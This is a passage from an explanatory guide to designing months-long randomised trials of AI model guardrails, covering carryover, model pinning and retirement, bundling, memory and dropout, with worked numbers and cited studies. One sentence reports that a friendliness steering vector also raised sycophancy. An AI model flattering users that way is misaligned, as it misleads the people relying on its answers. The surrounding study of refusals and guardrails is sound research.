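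Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body, but a gap won't remove carryover here, because Ruth won't forget how to write a conclusion in two weeks. Researchers can estimate the difference in carryover by adding each person's two scores and comparing the average totals for the two orders, which differ by exactly *C*ₗ − *C*ₛ. But this compares different people, so it lacks the precision a crossover gains by comparing each person with themselves, and a small trial could easily miss a carryover large enough to matter. The safe alternative is to analyse only the first period, which turns the crossover into an ordinary two-arm trial.

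Swapping conditions late in a study can settle little on its own, as *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) shows. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Only 18 returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower engagement.

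In that session, the two groups differed in both their history and their current tool, so either could explain a gap between them. Nobody continued under their old condition, so the study can't show what a fourth session would have looked like without the swap. With so few people in each group, one or two unusual participants could also move the averages. The design would have been more informative if people from each group had been randomly assigned to ChatGPT or no tool.

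Crossovers suit outcomes that respond quickly and carry over little from one period to the next, such as the minutes it takes to find a source or the annoyance caused by a refusal. They are a poor choice for unaided skill, because we want to measure lasting changes in it.

### Randomising single requests

A micro-randomised trial switches far more often. Health researchers use this design to test phone prompts, with a lottery at each suitable moment to decide whether the phone sends one. In a guardrail trial, the system could draw lots whenever an analyst asks for a conclusion, and then either write it or give a hint. The quantity to estimate is

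average outcome soon after a hint − average outcome soon after a full answer, for people with the same history up to that moment

If 300 people each make five such requests a week, there would be 39,000 lotteries in 26 weeks, enough to measure precisely how the immediate effect changes. If a hint adds 12 minutes to a section in the first month and 5 minutes in the sixth, people are probably getting better at using hints, provided that the requests are equally hard. But if analysts stop asking about hard problems, the later lotteries will involve easier ones, and a hint will add less time even if nobody has become more skilled. Researchers should therefore score the difficulty of each request before the lottery decides how the assistant responds.

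A micro-randomised trial also makes the assistant less predictable than a product people would want to buy, because it sometimes writes conclusions and sometimes only gives hints. A participant would quickly notice this and ask again until it wrote the conclusion. The trial should therefore randomise once per task, so that repeating a request doesn't change the type of response. Even then, participants are adapting to an unpredictable assistant, which may be more frustrating than a strict one. The trial can measure the effect of a hint at a particular moment, but it can't replace a comparison between six months of hints and six months of answers.

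### Giving both arms the same assistant at the end

Researchers can find out what people have learned by keeping the trial arms under different rules for six months and then putting everyone under the same rules for a short period. Any gap that remains between the arms during that period must come from what happened earlier.

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed this approach to user learning for online experiments at Google, to test whether people who saw different ads on the search page learned to ignore or notice ads in general. They found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove changes in how likely they were to click later ones. A run of pointless refusals might similarly teach analysts to stop asking, even after the rules improve. In a summary of the paper, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in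 ads* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues suggest that much of the method would also work for questions such as how often people visit a website or use a feature.

Suppose people under the loose regime are 0.30 SD ahead in month six. Everyone then uses the same assistant for two weeks, and the gap falls to 0.10 SD. This suggests that 0.10 SD of the original gap reflects lasting changes in the users, and that the other 0.20 SD came from the difference in the rules in force at the time.

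That interpretation rests on several assumptions. The post-period must be short enough that people don't learn or forget much, but not too short. The rules have just changed for at least one arm, and some of those people will spend the first few days experimenting. The same types of people must remain in both arms. Saved material must also be equal between the arms, or the researchers must count it as part of what persists. If Karim keeps his assistant's notes on old projects, the 0.10 SD includes the value of the notes as well as anything he has learned.

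The least plausible assumption is that earlier experience matters equally whichever assistant people end up with. Someone who has spent six months learning to use hints gains little from that skill when the assistant writes everything. Researchers can check this by splitting each arm at random for the post-period, with half getting the loose assistant and half the strict one. The scores might look like this, in standard deviations relative to people who had the strict assistant throughout:

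| Regime for the first six months | Loose assistant in the post-period | Strict assistant in the post-period |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Strict | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With the loose assistant, people who had it all along are 0.10 SD ahead of people used to the strict one. With the strict assistant, they are 0.05 SD behind, because they have had no practice with hints. A trial that compared the two groups only on the loose assistant would have reported that six months of generous help leaves people better off, and comparing them only on the strict assistant would have reversed that conclusion. The split also shows how the effect of the current rules depends on what people are used to. Loosening the rules helps people used to the strict assistant by 0.20 SD, while tightening them sets back people used to the loose one by 0.35 SD.

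An unaided test is a post-period in which every group works without an assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used this design with logic puzzles, after people had practised with no AI, expensive AI help or cheap AI help. Making help expensive resembles a guardrail because it discourages use without preventing it. Scores rose by 1.95 points with no AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with people learning less when help is easier to get, but the evidence is weak. The difference between no AI and cheap help had a *t*-value of 1.30, which is not statistically significant in a conventional two-sided test. People who had used AI also overestimated how well they did afterwards, which is another reason to test people instead of asking them.

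People given AI help in that study chose how much to use it, so their experiences differed. Use also varied in the persistence experiments. Liu and colleagues report that of the people who could use the AI in their second experiment, 61% mainly asked for answers, 27% asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. Researchers have to average the post-period gap over all of these people, because analysing only those who asked for answers would no longer compare randomly assigned groups.

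Detecting small persistent effects requires large samples. With 200 people per arm, the margin of error for a gap is about ±0.20 SD, so a remaining gap of 0.10 SD could not be distinguished from zero. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require almost 1,600 people per arm, or fewer if the analysis can adjust for earlier scores. Splitting the arms for the post-period doubles the number needed for each separate comparison. Researchers can therefore use a trial with a few hundred people to look for large habits and losses of skill, but finding none would not rule out adaptation.

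### Newcomers and experienced users in the same week

A post-period measures adaptation only at the end. Researchers can also track it during the trial by staggering start dates and comparing people who have used the same regime for different lengths of time. Newcomers and experienced users follow identical rules in this design, unlike in the workplace rollout, where teams move from one regime to another.

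Researchers recruit everyone at the start, then randomly assign each person a regime and a starting date. In week 26, the scores might be as follows:

| Regime | Six months' experience | First week |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 75 | 73 |
| Strict | 72 | 66 |

Users with six months of experience score 2 points higher than newcomers under the loose regime and 6 points higher under the strict one. Newcomers score 7 points higher under the loose regime than under the strict one, but experienced users score only 3 points higher, so adaptation has closed 4 points of the gap. Everyone did the same tasks in the same week, so a difficult month or a busy season can't explain the difference between newcomers and experienced users.

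The newcomers haven't worked under this regime before, but hardly any of them will be new to AI. Many will spend the waiting period using a chatbot that writes whatever they ask for. They will bring those habits to the strict assistant, so the 6 points will partly reflect the time they need to unlearn them. The researchers should record what people use while waiting, or give all of them the same ordinary assistant until they start. Some will also lose interest and drop out before their turn, which would leave an unusually keen group of newcomers.

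A full version of the design adds a new group in every period and needs a lot of people. Sadeghi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, therefore proposed an estimator that needs no late starters. It applies the difference-in-differences calculation to an ordinary randomised experiment:

learning by week *t* = (score in arm A in week *t* − score in arm A in week 1) − (score in arm B in week *t* − score in arm B in week 1)

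Suppose people under the loose regime scored 70 in week 1 and 75 in week 26, while those under the strict regime went from 63 to 72. The difference in improvement is 5 − 9 = −4. This matches the staggered comparison, but nobody has to wait. Because both arms are learning, the difference measures how much more people learned under one regime than under the other. It would be zero if both had improved by 10 points.

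The saving in participants can be large. With *n* people in total, *k* groups in the staggered design, individual variance σ² and a correlation ρ between the same person's scores in different periods, the variances of the two estimates are

staggered starts: 2*k*σ²/*n*

Microsoft's estimator: 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

Sadeghi and colleagues' version requires seven groups for six monthly periods. If ρ is 0.6, the variance is 14σ²/*n* for the staggered design and 3.2σ²/*n* for the alternative, so the staggered design needs more than four times as many people for the same precision. If only month six matters, adding one late group to each regime avoids recruiting most of the extra people.

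The less demanding estimator doesn't compare users within the same week. It attributes every change in the gap to learning, which is correct only if the immediate effect of the regimes would otherwise have stayed the same. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that seasonal changes can violate this assumption. If the quarter's final week brings urgent reports and hints are more of a nuisance under pressure, the gap will widen even if nobody has learned anything. In one of their examples, the treatment group saw a page about an update the first time they opened an application, while the other group saw the regular page. Views of the regular page fell by about 5% in the first three days, but by week three the effect was indistinguishable from zero. They treat the early change as user learning. However, the special page appeared only once, so its effect on total views was bound to shrink as people opened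 the application again.

Whichever method researchers use, they have to decide when learning begins. Microsoft's formula counts everything that happens in the first period as the immediate effect of the treatment. If that period is a month and people settle into their ways of asking within five conversations, the formula will attribute most of their early adaptation to the guardrails. The baseline should be each person's first assigned task, done in the first session, before the assistant has refused many requests.

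## Keeping the model and the guardrails constant for months

Comparing week 1 with week 26 shows what people have learned only if they used the same assistant in both weeks. That is hard to arrange for half a year because companies replace their models so often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what language models can do. In a 2026 analysis, it found that 17 models took the lead in turn between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times during a 26-week trial. Epoch AI counted any increase in the score, however small, so clear improvements were somewhat rarer.

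A pinned model, which researchers keep unchanged for the whole study, falls behind newer models. Suppose a six-month trial had pinned GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, on its release in August 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) in week 15, and participants could have opened it in another browser tab for the rest of the trial. Those under strict guardrails would have had more reason to do so. If the researchers update the model instead, they change the treatment during the trial, and better reports in month six may only reflect the new model's better writing.

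### Where the model comes from

How much a team can hold constant depends on where it gets the model.

| Source | What stays constant | What can still change | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the team's own servers | The model, its instructions, filters and memory software | Live web results and other outside material | A weaker model and a plainer interface |
| Dated version rented from a provider | The named version, plus whatever the team builds around it | The provider's own filters and software, and the retirement date | A plainer interface than people are used to |
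| Consumer product | Little besides the name | The model, instructions, memory, features and routing | Almost none |

Nobody outside the team can retire or alter a model that the team has downloaded, and the team can change its behaviour by any method, including steering vectors. But downloadable models are less capable than the leading ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch's index, compared with 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. It was roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months older. A trial that started with GLM-5.2 in June would have begun about seven months behind the leading models and ended about a year behind.

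Renting a dated version gives access to stronger models, but only until the provider retires them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its general models, three months for specialised variants such as chat versions, and as little as two weeks for previews, with exceptions for safety and compliance. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down the dated version of GPT-5 on 11 December, 183 days later. A 26-week trial that started everyone on the day of the announcement would have finished one day before the shutdown, but people who joined six weeks later would have lost the model after about 20 weeks.

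Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its *Model deprecations* also lists the earliest retirement date for current models, usually a year after release. Claude Opus 4.1 was retired one year after its release, so a six-month trial that started using it in March 2026 would have lost access in the last month. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. The safest plan is to choose a model soon after its release.

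Renting a model also restricts how researchers can build a regime. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let organisations new to its self-serve fine-tuning train their own versions of its models, so those teams have to rely on prompts and filters. Researchers also cannot change the temperature on Anthropic's newer models, a setting that controls how much replies vary from one attempt to the next.

A dated name doesn't prove that the model behind it stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that researchers rely on these names although outsiders hardly ever check them. It offers a way to check. Before a model writes each word or part of a word, it calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and some providers report a few of these probabilities. They vary slightly between identical requests, so researchers need to average many of them. Suppose the logarithm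 of one such probability averages −1.200 over 100 requests in the first week and −1.210 over 100 requests in week 10, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between requests. The standard error of the difference is

0.02 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.0028

The shift of 0.010 is about 3.5 times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With this kind of data, the paper's method can detect a single step of further training. The threshold has to be strict, because 26 weekly tests at the usual 5% level would produce 1.3 false alarms on average. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to keep the cost of such tests low for ordinary customers. The possible hidden changes it lists include further training, a switch to a compressed copy of the model and an edited system prompt.

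Consumer products are the most realistic option but also the least stable. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but plans to keep two dated versions available to developers until January 2027. A product can also change while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Willison (2026) notes that the causes were three separate problems in the software around the models, not the models themselves. One bug repeatedly deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning after a break, which made it seem forgetful. Anthropic explains that the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. A researcher following Claude Code users that spring could easily have attributed the decline to the users.

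A recently released dated version of the model is probably the best compromise for most guardrail trials. Self-hosting makes more sense when the guardrails require access to the model's activations or the study will last longer than a year.

### One model or a succession of models

Whether to update depends on which of two estimands the researchers want. The first is the difference between regimes on one unchanged model. The second is the difference across successive models:

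average outcome under regime A with models *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃ in turn − average outcome under regime B with the same models in turn

Someone studying whether hints build skill needs a pinned trial, which keeps the same model throughout, because a new model would make it unclear what caused any change in skill. An employer who will accept every update anyway has more use for a trial that lets the model change. The two trials can give very different results. For example, a hint-only rule might lower report quality by 4 points with the original model, whose hints are vague, but by only 1 point with its successor. A pinned trial would then show a 4-point loss, even though the employer's staff now use the successor and lose only 1 point.

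For the second estimand, recruiting more people can't make up for testing few models. A trial that enrols 1,000 analysts but updates the model twice has tested the regimes on just three models, in one order. Its results are weak evidence about how the regimes would fare with the next model.

Researchers who choose to update the model should switch both arms on the same day. If the loose arm switched a week earlier, that week's difference between the arms would include the benefit of the better model. Researchers should also give everyone the same announcement and avoid updating in weeks when a report is required.

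Updating the model in both arms at the same time doesn't keep the regimes constant, because two models can follow the same instruction differently. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave nine models the same potentially problematic requests and classified the replies. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used flat refusals the most, while Anthropic's Claude model tended to redirect people to something related. Refusals under Ruth's rules could therefore become blunter after a model update, even if nobody edits the rules.

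The team then has to decide whether to keep the wording of the rules or the model's behaviour constant. Keeping the wording shows what happens when an employer writes a policy and leaves it alone. To keep the behaviour constant, the team revises the instructions until the new model gives hints, drafts and refusals about as often as the old one did, and in a similar manner. Keeping the behaviour constant seems better for most trials, since participants experience the behaviour and never see the wording. The team should make these revisions using only test prompts and finish them before the switch, so that nobody can adjust a regime after seeing which arm is ahead.

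### When one rule changes several things

Bundling occurs when a rule meant to limit one thing also changes others. If Ruth's assistant is told to give only hints, its replies will probably become shorter and cooler as well. It may also decline to summarise sources, because a summary resembles a conclusion. If her reports get worse, any of these changes could be the cause. Similarly, the steering vector for friendliness also raised sycophancy.

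In April 2026 Anthropic tried to make its coding assistant, Claude Code, less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), a new instruction capped its final replies at 100 words and the text between its tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a program) at 25. Combined with other prompt changes, the limits made Claude Code write worse code, and Anthropic removed them after four days. In later tests, Anthropic measured a 3% drop in quality for two models.

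The manner of a refusal can be part of the bundle too. Zheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 evaluations of replies to ambiguous requests, such as how to start a fire without matches. The study assigned each person a harmless or harmful motive for asking, then showed them a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
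- an offer of related help
- "partial compliance", a general answer that leaves out the usable details without saying so

Flat refusals got the worst reactions. They lowered scores on positive measures such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again more than twice as much as partial compliance did, and the other two kinds fell in between. The motive had almost no effect on reactions.

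This is good evidence that the manner of a refusal matters. But partial compliance differs from a flat refusal in content as well as manner, because it gives people some information. Comparing refusals with and without a reason is cleaner, since neither provides what the person asked for, and the explained refusals did better. Participants were playing a role and reading single, prewritten replies, so partial compliance might lose its advantage over six months of real work. An analyst who discovered that her assistant had been vague on purpose could start to doubt its complete answers too.

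Researchers can reduce bundling by giving both arms the same limits on length and the same instructions on tone. Some bundling will remain, because a hint will be shorter than a draft. Researchers therefore have to say whether they are estimating the effect of the whole package or of the intended limit alone. The package is usually what an employer would adopt, and a trial can estimate its effect without separating the effects of its parts.

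### Checking the regimes

A regime check tests whether each arm's assistant behaves as the researchers intended. Before the trial, the team writes a fixed set of test prompts, perhaps 100 that the strict rule should affect and 100 that it shouldn't. The team runs every prompt several times in both arms, since replies vary. Raters who don't know which arm a reply came from then record whether it is a full answer, a hint or a refusal, and score its tone and accuracy. The second 100 prompts check for bundling, where the rule also changes answers to questions it doesn't cover, for example by making them shorter or less accurate.

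The team should repeat the check every week or two, and whenever anything changes. If 90 of the first 100 prompts get hints, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the check would detect a fall to 70% but could miss one to 85%. Some tests should be long conversations in which a simulated user keeps pressing for the full answer, because participants will do that.

Even a careful check can miss a modest loss of quality. Anthropic tested its word limits internally for weeks and saw no problem, and found the 3% loss only when it ran broader tests. If a change lowers an assistant's completion rate on test tasks from 70% to 67%, a team would need roughly 3,700 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, though fewer if both versions do the same tasks. Few research teams can run that many every week, but teams can keep a dated record of every change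 to the prompt, filters and software, so that they know where to look if scores shift.

Besides testing how the assistant would respond to set prompts, researchers should log what it does with participants. They should record each intervention separately, with the request, the reply, the rule that applied and the model version. The log should include interventions that participants can't see, such as a filter that rewrites a sentence. Researchers should also ask participants how far the assistant went along with their requests. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the type of reply accounted for about half of the variation in people's answers to that question, which confirms that they noticed the differences between replies. If Ruth and Karim's colleagues gave the same answers in both arms, the regimes would hardly differ in practice, even if the logs recorded differences.

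An assistant's refusal rate can change greatly even if its model and its rule for declining questions stay the same. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month deployment of AVA, an assistant that answers questions about economic development from World Bank reports, with more than 2,200 participants in 116 countries. AVA checks whether its sources support each draft answer. If the evidence is too thin or contradictory, it declines, explains why and suggests other ways to ask. At first its library held about 50 reports, and AVA declined 40–70% of queries. On 9 July 2025 the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, and the rate fell below 10% and stayed there.

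Someone who joined in May and someone who joined in August therefore used very different assistants under apparently the same rule. Karnatak and colleagues estimate that people who returned for several sessions saved about 1.8 to 3.3 hours a week more than those who came once, after adjusting for earlier differences, although neither figure is significant at the 5% level. But people who arrived before July met more refusals, which could have put them off returning, so the returning users may have had a better assistant on average. The study also assigned access by lottery, and comparing the lottery groups showed no detectable difference in time saved.

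Fixed test prompts would help to interpret a drop in how often the assistant declines requests. If it declines fewer of the fixed prompts, the assistant has changed. If it declines as many of those as before but fewer of people's real requests, people have probably changed what they ask. In a guardrail trial, researchers should either freeze the document library or expand it for both arms on the same day. They also have to pin the version of every model involved. AVA, for example, uses four models just to assess evidence, interpret the question, draft the answer and check it.

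### Memory makes every assistant different

With memory, participants in the same arm gradually come to have different assistants. In simplified form,

reply = model(rules, message, saved notes)

new saved notes = old saved notes + what the assistant keeps from this conversation

On the first day the notes are empty, so Karim and a colleague under the same regime would get much the same reply to the same message. Suppose Karim asks for long drafts in the first week and the colleague asks for criticism. The notes record these preferences and shape later replies, which influence what each of them asks for next. By month six, Karim could get a finished section and his colleague a list of objections in reply to the same message.

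These differences all arise after random assignment, so they don't undermine it, but they do change what the trial estimates. The treatment is a rule about what the assistant may store and use, and its effect includes everything people build up under that rule. Researchers shouldn't adjust for the amount or content of the notes, because that would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Memory can also weaken a regime. If a strict assistant saves the note "prefers complete conclusions", it may start to give conclusions instead of hints. Tests on a new account would miss this because its memory is empty. The team should also run the test prompts with copies of some participants' saved notes, with their permission, and compare the results with those from an empty memory. If the strict assistant gives hints in 90% of tests without notes but only 65% with six months of notes, the regime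 has loosened for the people who use it most.

One solution is to let the assistant remember facts about projects but not preferences about how much help to give. Another is to save only what the user chooses, as AVA does. That makes the notes easier to inspect, but people who save a lot will still end up with a different assistant from people who save little. When the team updates the model, it should repeat these tests with the old notes, since the new model may use them differently.

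### Why not compare only the people who met a refusal

People's own behaviour helps to determine whether they meet a refusal. If a study of refusals includes only people who met one, it therefore no longer compares randomly assigned groups.

Suppose each arm has 50 analysts who take on ambitious problems and score 80, and 50 who do routine work and score 60, and that the guardrails don't affect anyone's score. Under strict guardrails, every analyst is eventually refused something, while under loose ones, refusals happen mostly to the ambitious analysts.

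| | Strict regime | Loose regime |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious analysts who met a refusal | 50 | 20 |
| Routine analysts who met a refusal | 50 | 5 |
| Average score of those who met a refusal | 70 | 76 |
| Average score of the whole arm | 70 | 70 |

The loose regime appears to be 6 points better among people who met a refusal, although it makes no difference to anyone.

Comparisons within one arm are no safer. One AVA user told the researchers that he kept rephrasing a question until he got an answer, while another said that repeated refusals would send him to Google. The first might get five refusals on a single question and the second only one before leaving. The number of refusals therefore partly measures persistence, and if persistent people also write better reports, refusals will seem to improve the work.

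Like the amount of use, the number of refusals is therefore an outcome to compare between whole arms. To study the refusals themselves, researchers can create the same occasion for them in both arms, for instance by requiring a report whose conclusion the strict assistant won't draft. They can also run the strict rule silently in the loose arm, marking the requests it would have declined without blocking them. In the first session, the people whose requests are marked should resemble the people who meet refusals in the strict arm, so the two groups can be compared fairly. The comparison becomes less reliable after that, because Ruth, in the strict arm, stops asking for what her assistant declines, while Karim, in the loose arm, keeps making such requests.

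## Who joins, who complies and who drops out

Researchers can randomly assign analysts to regimes, but the analysts decide whether to join the trial, whether to stick with their assigned assistant, and whether to submit the final report. The decision to join limits whom the results describe. Later decisions are a more serious problem because the regime can influence them, and the analysts who remain in the two arms may then no longer be comparable.

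### When people refuse to work without AI

Both kinds of choice spoiled an experiment that METR began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). In an earlier experiment, in early 2025, METR had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The earlier experiment had 16 developers, according to Fortune, and the new one had 10 of them plus 47 new recruits. Developers listed tasks they meant to do in their own projects, and METR then randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI.

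The 57 developers supplied data on more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much AI now speeds developers up.

METR's main reason is that more developers than before declined to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

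METR expects these choices to make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 70 is only 11%. The lottery still allows a fair comparison within those 70 tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

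Unfinished tasks can bias the comparison between work with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the hardest ones, the times without AI come from easier tasks than the times with AI, which would again hide part of the time AI saves.

The direction of the bias is plausible, but nobody knows its size. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, although in the first experiment they had expected a speed-up and got a slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the public data, suggests that developers' expectations have some predictive value. AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the others and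 6% overall. If half of all tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD stresses that this is not a correction, since no data exist on what is missing. TFD also chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference between the two groups of tasks.

METR lists several ways to continue, some much better suited to a months-long study than others. Short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should improve compliance, but they can't show what develops over months. Observational data and questionnaires don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack random assignment, and METR has found developers' own estimates of their speed-up unreliable. Tests of AI agents working alone don't include a human partner.

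Fixed tasks are more promising because people can't withhold them, although they are less realistic than tasks people choose. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of such trials, lists standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions. METR could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but METR expects it to put off even more developers and to make real effects harder to detect.

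### Keeping an assistant in both arms

A guardrail trial can assign each person to a single regime without asking anyone to give up AI for months. This removes the main cause of METR's problem, but some of the problem's consequences remain.

| Problem in METR's experiment | What happens if both arms keep an assistant |
|---|---|
| People decline to join because they would have to work without AI | Mostly disappears, though some will decline because they might get the strict regime |
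| Participants keep tasks out of the experiment | Disappears for set tasks, but people may still keep tasks from a strict assistant |
| Participants leave tasks without AI unfinished | Shrinks, but people may abandon tasks that the assistant declines |
| AI changes which tasks people attempt | Remains, and becomes an outcome to compare |
| People can't say how long a task took because they did other work while an agent ran | Remains |

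Unaided tests bring back a little of the first problem, but asking people to work unaided for a few hours over six months is a much smaller request than asking them to do so for half of their working time.

Participants also have to agree, before random assignment, to work under either regime. If the only analysts who agree are those who don't much mind an assistant's refusals, strict guardrails may appear harmless in the trial. An employer who then imposes them on everybody could get a different result. Researchers should therefore count the people who decline and ask them why. They can also make the strict regime easier to accept by promising everyone a choice of assistant once the trial ends.

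Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) used a similar promise in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Over three semesters, 42 instructors, who taught 7,200 students, designed AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that withhold final answers. A lottery decided whether each class would start using its tool at once or at least one term later. Instructors in the delayed group could still expect to use the tools they had designed, which gave them a reason to stay in the trial.

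Instructors submitted their design and chose their outcome measures before they learned their assignment, so the result of the lottery could not influence either. Three classes withdrew after the lottery assigned them to the delayed group, but before anyone told the instructors. This reduces precision somewhat, but the withdrawals can't be a reaction to the assignment.

Delayed access limits how long the two groups can be compared. Every instructor in the delayed group introduced the tool the next time they taught the course, so the trial provides little evidence about effects beyond one term. To compare two regimes over six months, researchers would have to ask people to wait six months for the one they prefer.

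Li and colleagues measured learning only with "AI-proof" assessments, which were supervised, in-person exams taken mostly on paper and otherwise on locked-down or restricted computers. Exams protected only by a syllabus rule or an honour code did not count. Scores rose by 0.32 SD relative to the delayed classes (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Unaided tests in a guardrail trial need the same protection, because people who have worked with an assistant for months have good reason to open one during a difficult test.

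Instructors' and students' choices still affected who was in the analysis. The researchers dropped ten class-terms (a class in one term) from the analysis of learning because their exams were not AI-proof. They had not preregistered this rule because they hadn't foreseen the problem. The rule is sensible, but it would remove different kinds of classes from the two groups if introducing AI in lessons also makes instructors more likely to allow it in exams.

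They also left two classes out of the main analysis because the instructors had barely carried out their plans. One instructor ran out of time to make the tool accurate enough, and the other hardly told students about it. Leaving these classes out makes the tools look easier to adopt than they were. Additional analyses that included them gave similar results.

Consent also matters, because the researchers had individual scores only for students in the AI classes who agreed to share them (79% on average). The delayed classes lost nobody this way. The universities also supplied summaries for whole classes, which gave an effect of 0.26 SD instead of 0.32 SD. Part of the difference may arise because students who withheld their scores did worse. A firm could similarly supply a team's average score when some members don't want to share their own.

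### Two weeks without AI

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who would stop using AI for $40 a week. The study had 625 participants, most of whom used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. A lottery assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services while they abstained.

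The researchers asked the control group to abstain for a day, rather than carry on as usual, partly to keep the two groups from dropping out at different rates and partly to discourage participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The groups still dropped out at different rates. Surprisingly, 85.9% of the two-week group, which had the harder task, completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. The most likely reason is money. Both groups could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the bonus for abstaining was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. A guardrail trial can avoid this by paying both arms the same amount for the same reports and tests.

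Among those who finished, 81.4% of the two-week group had abstained fully, compared with 91.6% of the one-day group. Of everyone the lottery assigned, including those who dropped out, 69.9% of the two-week group and 68.0% of the one-day group finished and abstained fully.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with one day (*p* = 0.03). To handle missing answers, Zhao and colleagues assumed that people who left would have answered like those who stayed and had similar recorded data. They got similar results when they instead gave more weight to participants who resembled the leavers. Both methods rely on the recorded data to explain why people left. If some left because of a bad week that no survey captured, neither method corrects for it.

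### When dissatisfied people leave

A frustrating regime's ratings can improve as it drives people away. Suppose that under Ruth's strict regime, 75 analysts rate their assistant 5 out of 6 and 25 rate it 1, for an average of 4.0. Under Karim's loose regime, all 100 analysts rate theirs 4.4. If the 25 unhappy analysts then leave, the strict assistant's average rises to 5.0, above the loose assistant's 4.4, although nobody has changed their mind. Report scores can rise in the same way if the analysts whose work has suffered most leave.

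The best protection is to treat quitting the assistant and quitting the study as separate events. Someone who stops using the strict assistant in week 9 can still write the set reports and sit the unaided tests. Researchers should pay her for both and count her scores towards the strict regime. Some people will still leave the study, as in the patent-law experiment, where only 91 of 133 lawyers completed the protocol.

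Researchers can calculate how much the missing scores of people who left could have distorted the result. The retail researchers did this for documents that pairs never produced, using a method from Lee's *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008). Lee studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. A lottery decided who could enrol, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme also affected who had a job.

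Suppose each arm of a guardrail trial starts with 100 analysts. After six months, 90 remain under the loose regime and 75 under the strict one. If the strict regime drove away people who would have stayed under the loose one, the loose arm contains 15 people whose counterparts are missing from the strict arm. As a share of those who remain in the loose arm, they make up

(0.90 − 0.75) / 0.90 = 1/6

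Nobody can tell which 15 they are, so researchers remove the best sixth of the loose arm's scores and then, separately, the worst sixth. Suppose the loose arm's 90 scores average 70, with the best 15 averaging 85 and the worst 15 averaging 50, and the strict arm's 75 scores average 72.

| Scores kept in the loose arm | Average, loose regime | Strict minus loose |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 70 | +2 |
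| Without the best 15 | 67 | +5 |
| Without the worst 15 | 74 | −2 |

The strict regime seemed 2 points better, but its true effect on the people who would stay under either regime could be anywhere from −2 to +5 points. Chance differences between the arms add to this uncertainty.

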